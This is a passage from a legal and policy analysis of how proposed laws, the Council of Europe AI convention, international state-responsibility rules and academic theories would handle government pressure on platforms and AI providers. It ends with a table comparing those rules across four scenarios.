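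Another exception lets an agency give instructions about its own official use of an AI system. An agency that buys a chatbot could tell the vendor how the agency's copy should answer, but the exception would not cover threats over the version the vendor sells to everyone else.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on September 16, 2026, by 18 votes to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. The committee also adopted a substitute text that limited the exception for investigations and enforcement to federal law; the original exception had included state law. The bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House.

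Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, supported a remedy for jawboning. Reuters' *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks* (2026) reports that she said the bill would have let the comedian Jimmy Kimmel sue after the FCC's chairman pressed station owners to stop airing his show. But she objected to how the bill treats AI. Roll Call reports that she gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that the employee could be sued because no federal law sets standards for AI, so the exception for law enforcement would not apply. Cruz disagreed but promised to keep working with her on the AI provisions.

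Her example is weaker than it seems because a request alone is not coercion, and the Atomic Energy Act already restricts some nuclear information. But the bill also counts an implied possibility of "unfavorable action" as coercion. A company that sells to the Energy Department might well worry about its contracts, so a cautious department lawyer could tell staff not to make the call.

The strongest objection to the bill comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which warns that too strict a ban may deter agencies from giving platforms helpful information in an emergency, while broad exemptions would let officials relabel their pressure as something permitted. The bill partly answers the first concern by directing courts to consider whether a message was factual and disclaimed legal force. It also requires the government to defend employees who ask and to pay any judgment against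 them, unless they acted in a "willful and wanton manner". An employee who makes an honest mistake would therefore not have to pay the judgment, though being sued would still be unpleasant.

Cantwell also wanted judges to approve a consent decree under the bill only if it served the public interest. This requirement addressed a real risk that an administration could use such suits to make generous settlements with its political allies. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which included this requirement and other changes.

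Two other bills would go further. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the Preventing AI Censorship Act would let people sue federal employees who "coerce, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to suppress or distort its outputs because of the viewpoint they express. It would also cover attempts to change a model's training data or system instructions for that purpose, which the JAWBONE Act mentions only indirectly. But the word "encourage" would cover a good deal of ordinary criticism. For example, an official who publicly asked a developer to stop its chatbot from praising terrorists would be encouraging it to suppress a viewpoint.

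Senator Eric Schmitt's bill would instead penalize platforms, removing their Section 230 protection when they base content decisions on government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. That would give platforms a reason to refuse improper requests. But it would also punish companies for giving in to threats, and could discourage them from acting on a correct warning about a fake account.

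### Private actors "acting on their behalf"

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, takes a different approach in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires countries to apply its rules to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". According to its explanatory report, this covers companies working under a government contract and activities that a public authority delegates to a company or directs it to carry out.

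For private companies not acting on a government's behalf, each country must address the risks of AI but may choose whether to apply the convention's obligations or take other measures. A company hired to moderate a city's website would fall under the stricter rule for companies acting on a government's behalf. A platform that lowers its threshold for removing posts after a phone call from an official probably would not, unless the official directed the change.

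The convention does little to resolve the difficult cases, because it doesn't define when a company acts on a government's behalf. It also has no court where users could file complaints, and it exempts activities that protect national security. But it aims to make countries pass their own laws, and it requires them to ensure that people affected by an AI system with significant effects on human rights can get enough information to contest decisions based on it, which would be very useful to users.

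The United States signed the convention under President Biden, as did the EU and the United Kingdom. Signing alone does not bind a country to the convention's terms. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

### Treating AI vendors as state actors

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* (Columbia Law Review, 2019) that American courts should hold vendors directly responsible by treating them as state actors if their AI systems "directly influence government decisions". Agencies that lose a lawsuit over an algorithm often say they can't explain or repair it, and the vendor that could do so is usually not a defendant.

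One of their examples comes from Houston, where the school district used a private company's software to rate teachers and decide whom to dismiss. The company treated its calculations as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim against the district go to trial, and the parties later settled. If the company had been a state actor too, the teachers could have sued it for violating their constitutional rights.

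Suing the vendor could also avoid a qualified immunity defense. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court held that guards at a privately run prison could not claim qualified immunity, and a commercial AI vendor probably could not either. But this helps mainly in cases about state and local agencies, because in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against private companies working for the federal government.

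The proposal's main weakness is its breadth. ChatGPT directly influenced the decisions to end NEH grants, but OpenAI had not designed it for that purpose and presumably did not know what Fox was asking. It would be unreasonable to treat OpenAI as a state actor because one official opened an account. *Halleck*, decided the same year, also makes the argument from public functions harder to win, because few functions have belonged exclusively to governments.

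Crawford and Schultz could reply that their main concern is vendors that build systems for government decisions, and that such a vendor participates jointly in the result. Limiting the rule to those vendors would address most of the objection. The limited rule would not cover a platform that removes posts under its own policies, because no government decision is involved.

Mei and Broyde go further than Crawford and Schultz. They would subject any system that performs public functions to constitutional review, and would let people resist a system that intrudes on their conscience without waiting for it to harm them. Allowing this early resistance would remove much of the difficulty of proving causation, but federal courts generally require a more definite injury.

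### The international rules on state responsibility

International law has more precise terms for attribution. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. Courts often treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

Article 5 attributes an entity's conduct to the state if domestic law empowers the entity to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and it is acting in that capacity. Private prison guards are a standard example. Article 8 does the same for people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. Under Article 11, other private conduct becomes the state's "if and to the extent that the State acknowledges and adopts the conduct" as its own.

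Judge McMahon's reasoning resembles Article 11, since she held that officials had adopted ChatGPT's answers. A court applying international law wouldn't need that article in her case, because a separate rule already attributes officials' own acts to the state.

Government funding carries little weight under Article 8, just as it did in *Rendell-Baker*. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contras, a rebel force. But it did not attribute the Contras' abuses to the United States, because there was not enough evidence that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, paying for a rating tool does not make a government responsible for each advertiser that uses it.

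A public demand to remove an app is more likely to meet the test. If Apple removed the app because the attorney general told it to, the removal might count as conduct on the state's instructions. If the attorney general then took credit for the removal on television, a user could also argue that the state is responsible under Article 11, though that article requires more than approval. In *United States v. Iran* (1980), the International Court of Justice held that Iran became responsible for the militants' occupation of the U.S. embassy after Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

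A state remains responsible for its own part in what a proxy does, even though the control requirement seems to give states a reason to work through proxies. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, although it wasn't responsible for everything they did. This resembles the American rule that an official's threat is unlawful whether or not the threatened company becomes a state actor.

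The articles only provide rules for deciding whose act a removal was, so a user whose post was removed also needs a separate right, such as freedom of expression under a human rights treaty, and a court that can hear the claim.

### Abridging speech without coercion

In *Courting Censorship*, Hamburger (2024) argues that American courts have misread the First Amendment. He notes that the amendment forbids "prohibiting" the free exercise of religion but forbids even "abridging" the freedom of speech. To abridge means to reduce, and a government can reduce that freedom by working through a private company without coercing it. Hamburger is a law professor at Columbia and heads the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented individual plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

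He therefore rejects the *Blum* test in speech cases against the government, and thinks officials have learned from it that censorship is safe if it is private and not too coercive. He also argues that a policy abridging free speech is void from the start, so plaintiffs shouldn't have to prove that it suppressed anything.

This would change the outcome for a quiet threshold change. If an agency had a policy of getting platforms to remove certain opinions, the official's phone call could be unlawful even without a threat. Hamburger would probably also object to paying for rating tools meant to reduce the reach of American news outlets.

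Hamburger rejects the objection that officials would have to stop persuading companies. He argues that the First Amendment restricts laws and policies, not every request, and that officials may reduce speech as long as they don't diminish the freedom of speech. On his view, an official may still ask a newspaper to consider dropping a story that would damage national security.

That reply doesn't provide a clear enough test. Suppose the CDC routinely answers platforms' questions about whether health claims are true, knowing that the platforms may remove the false ones. The practice is a policy and it reduces speech. A judge would still have to decide whether it diminishes the freedom of speech, and Hamburger distinguishes that from reducing speech without explaining how to tell them apart. The Supreme Court also reaffirmed the line between persuasion and coercion in *Vullo*, so lower courts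 are not free to adopt his approach. His argument about proof is also limited, because a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury however judges interpret "abridging".

Lakier disputes some of the history behind his argument. She thinks the Biden administration's pressure on platforms may have been new in scale, but that the scale reflected the size of the platforms, and that some evidence suggests the pressure was less effective than earlier campaigns. She would keep the rule against threats and promises but not rely on courts alone to enforce it. She also calls for reforms to make it easier for people to get to court, by Congress and the executive branch and possibly by other governments.

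The JAWBONE Act would do some of this by letting state attorneys general sue. Reforms that depend on the executive branch are less reliable, because an administration that wants to pressure companies can usually revoke its own internal rules.

Hamburger's criticism of qualified immunity could be adopted without the rest of his theory. He objects that the defense protects every official who acts where the law is unclear, regardless of what power the official was using or how much opportunity the official had to consult government lawyers. An official who spends months pressing platforms to change their rules has plenty of time to ask a lawyer, unlike a police officer making an arrest.

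### Records of officials' contacts

Some proposed rules would make government influence easier to discover without changing the definition of coercion. The JAWBONE Act would require federal agencies to report to a central portal, at least every 120 days, on their contacts with broadcasters, platforms and AI providers about expression. A public website would summarize each contact and identify any request for a content action. Leaders of two congressional committees could read the full record.

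The definition includes spoken communications, so agencies would have to report a phone call about "doing more". But they would rely partly on "employee self-reporting" to learn of such calls, and an official who wanted to hide one would be unlikely to report it. The bill excludes classified information, contacts about child abuse images and contacts covered by its exception for investigations. Inspectors general would check every two years whether agencies were excluding too much.

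Masnick expects the reporting requirement to be burdensome to comply with, but thinks it would probably show that most contacts are routine. Officials could then also use the record to answer exaggerated accusations. EFF warns that treating all contact as unconstitutional would deter useful cooperation. Listing a contact on a website doesn't treat it as unconstitutional, but an election official might still hesitate to warn a platform about a fake account if critics could present the entry as evidence of censorship.

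Before Cruz and Wyden introduced their bill, a draft bill proposed only a study of how the government interacts with AI platforms. The Cato Institute replied that the problem had already been studied enough and that officials should have to disclose relevant contacts, while protecting classified and private information.

### Records of prompts and thresholds

A portal would show what an official asked for but not what the company did. To connect the two, a user would need the company's record of when it changed the threshold, the old and new values, the reason, the model versions and the removed post's score. In the earlier example, even a speaker who knew the score could not be sure why the company had lowered the threshold. A portal entry about a call three days before the change could reduce that doubt, especially if the company's log listed no other reason.

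The JAWBONE Act does not require companies to keep such logs. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but content moderation is not on its list of high-risk uses.

A law that made American platforms publish this information would face a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that X was likely to succeed in challenging parts of a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Publishing thresholds would also help spammers get around them. A law could avoid most of these problems by requiring companies only to preserve the records for a few years and produce them under court order. Storing every old model might be expensive for a small platform, so the law could limit this duty to the largest ones.

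Government agencies have a weaker case for secrecy. The Federal Records Act already requires them to preserve records of their decisions, which should include a prompt used to choose which grants to end. But the records the government first produced in the NEH case did not mention AI. An explicit duty to save the prompt, the model's name, its answers and the name of the official who adopted them would make such an omission harder.

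### The budget office's rules for agencies

The Office of Management and Budget has issued general rules for how federal agencies use AI. Under its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, AI was presumed to affect people's rights when an agency used it for "blocking, removing, hiding, or limiting the reach of protected speech". Agencies had to test such systems, assess their effects and give people a way to contest harmful decisions.

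The Trump administration replaced the 2024 memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which combines the earlier categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact" AI. The new memorandum keeps the test of whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and it covers decisions that significantly affect civil liberties. An agency that uses a model to hide lawful comments on its own page should therefore still have to follow the stricter rules, including testing and human oversight.

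These memos offer weak protection because agencies can grant waivers and the public generally can't sue to enforce them. The 2024 version was still in force when Fox typed his prompt in March 2025, and it didn't stop him. But the memos can prevent harm in an agency that takes them seriously, and if an agency doesn't follow them, that could help a plaintiff show that officials hadn't reviewed a model's answers. They don't apply to a private company's own moderation, even if an official influenced it.

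### How the rules apply to the four situations

The table assumes that the rating tool's developer is private, that the attorney general's demand implied a penalty and that the phone call did not.

| Proposed rule | Agency's own prompt | Funded rating tool | Public demand to remove an app | Quiet threshold change | Lawful activity it might deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAWBONE Act's ban on coercion | Misses it. Ending a grant is not pressure on a platform. | Misses it, unless officials threaten companies that won't use the tool. | Catches it, unless the government proves an exception. | Misses it without at least an implied threat. | Urgent warnings about health or security |
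| Council of Europe convention | Catches it. | Catches it only if the developer acts on the agency's behalf. | Mostly misses it, because the removal need not involve AI. | Probably misses it, unless the official directed the change. | Bids by small firms for public contracts |
| Crawford and Schultz | The agency is already responsible. The rule might add the vendor. | Misses it, unless an agency bases its own decisions on the ratings. | Misses it. | Misses it. | Sales of general-purpose AI to agencies |
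| State responsibility articles | Other articles already make it the state's act. | Misses it, because funding is not control. | May catch it as an instruction or an adopted act. | Probably misses it. | Little, since users can rarely invoke them directly |
| Hamburger | Probably catches it. | Probably catches it if the purpose was to reduce speech. | Catches it. | Catches it if the call was part of a policy that abridged free speech. | Answering platforms' factual questions |
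| Lakier | Not aimed at it. | Misses it, unless officials promise a company benefits for suppressing speech. | Catches it. | Misses it without a threat or promise. | Hard bargaining with companies |
| Contact reports and logs | A saved prompt would reveal it. | Reveals officials' promotion of the tool to platforms. | Reveals any private messages behind the demand. | Reveals it if the official reports the call and the company keeps its log. | Quick, informal warnings |
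| Budget office memos | Cover it, but users can't enforce them. | Miss it. | Miss it. | Miss it. | Harmless experiments with AI by agency staff |

Most of these rules don't cover the government-funded rating tool, and broadening them to cover it could bind a private critic to the First Amendment for taking a grant. Private raters also have free speech rights. If Congress thinks an agency should not pay for ratings of American news outlets, it can restrict the agency's spending, as the *Daily Wire* decree did for the State Department.

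The quiet threshold change is harder to deal with because a lawful request and an unlawful demand can have the same effect on the classifier. Complete records would help a user prove that the call caused the removal, but under current law and the JAWBONE Act the user would still lose if the official had only persuaded the company. Disclosure would at least let voters and journalists judge the request.
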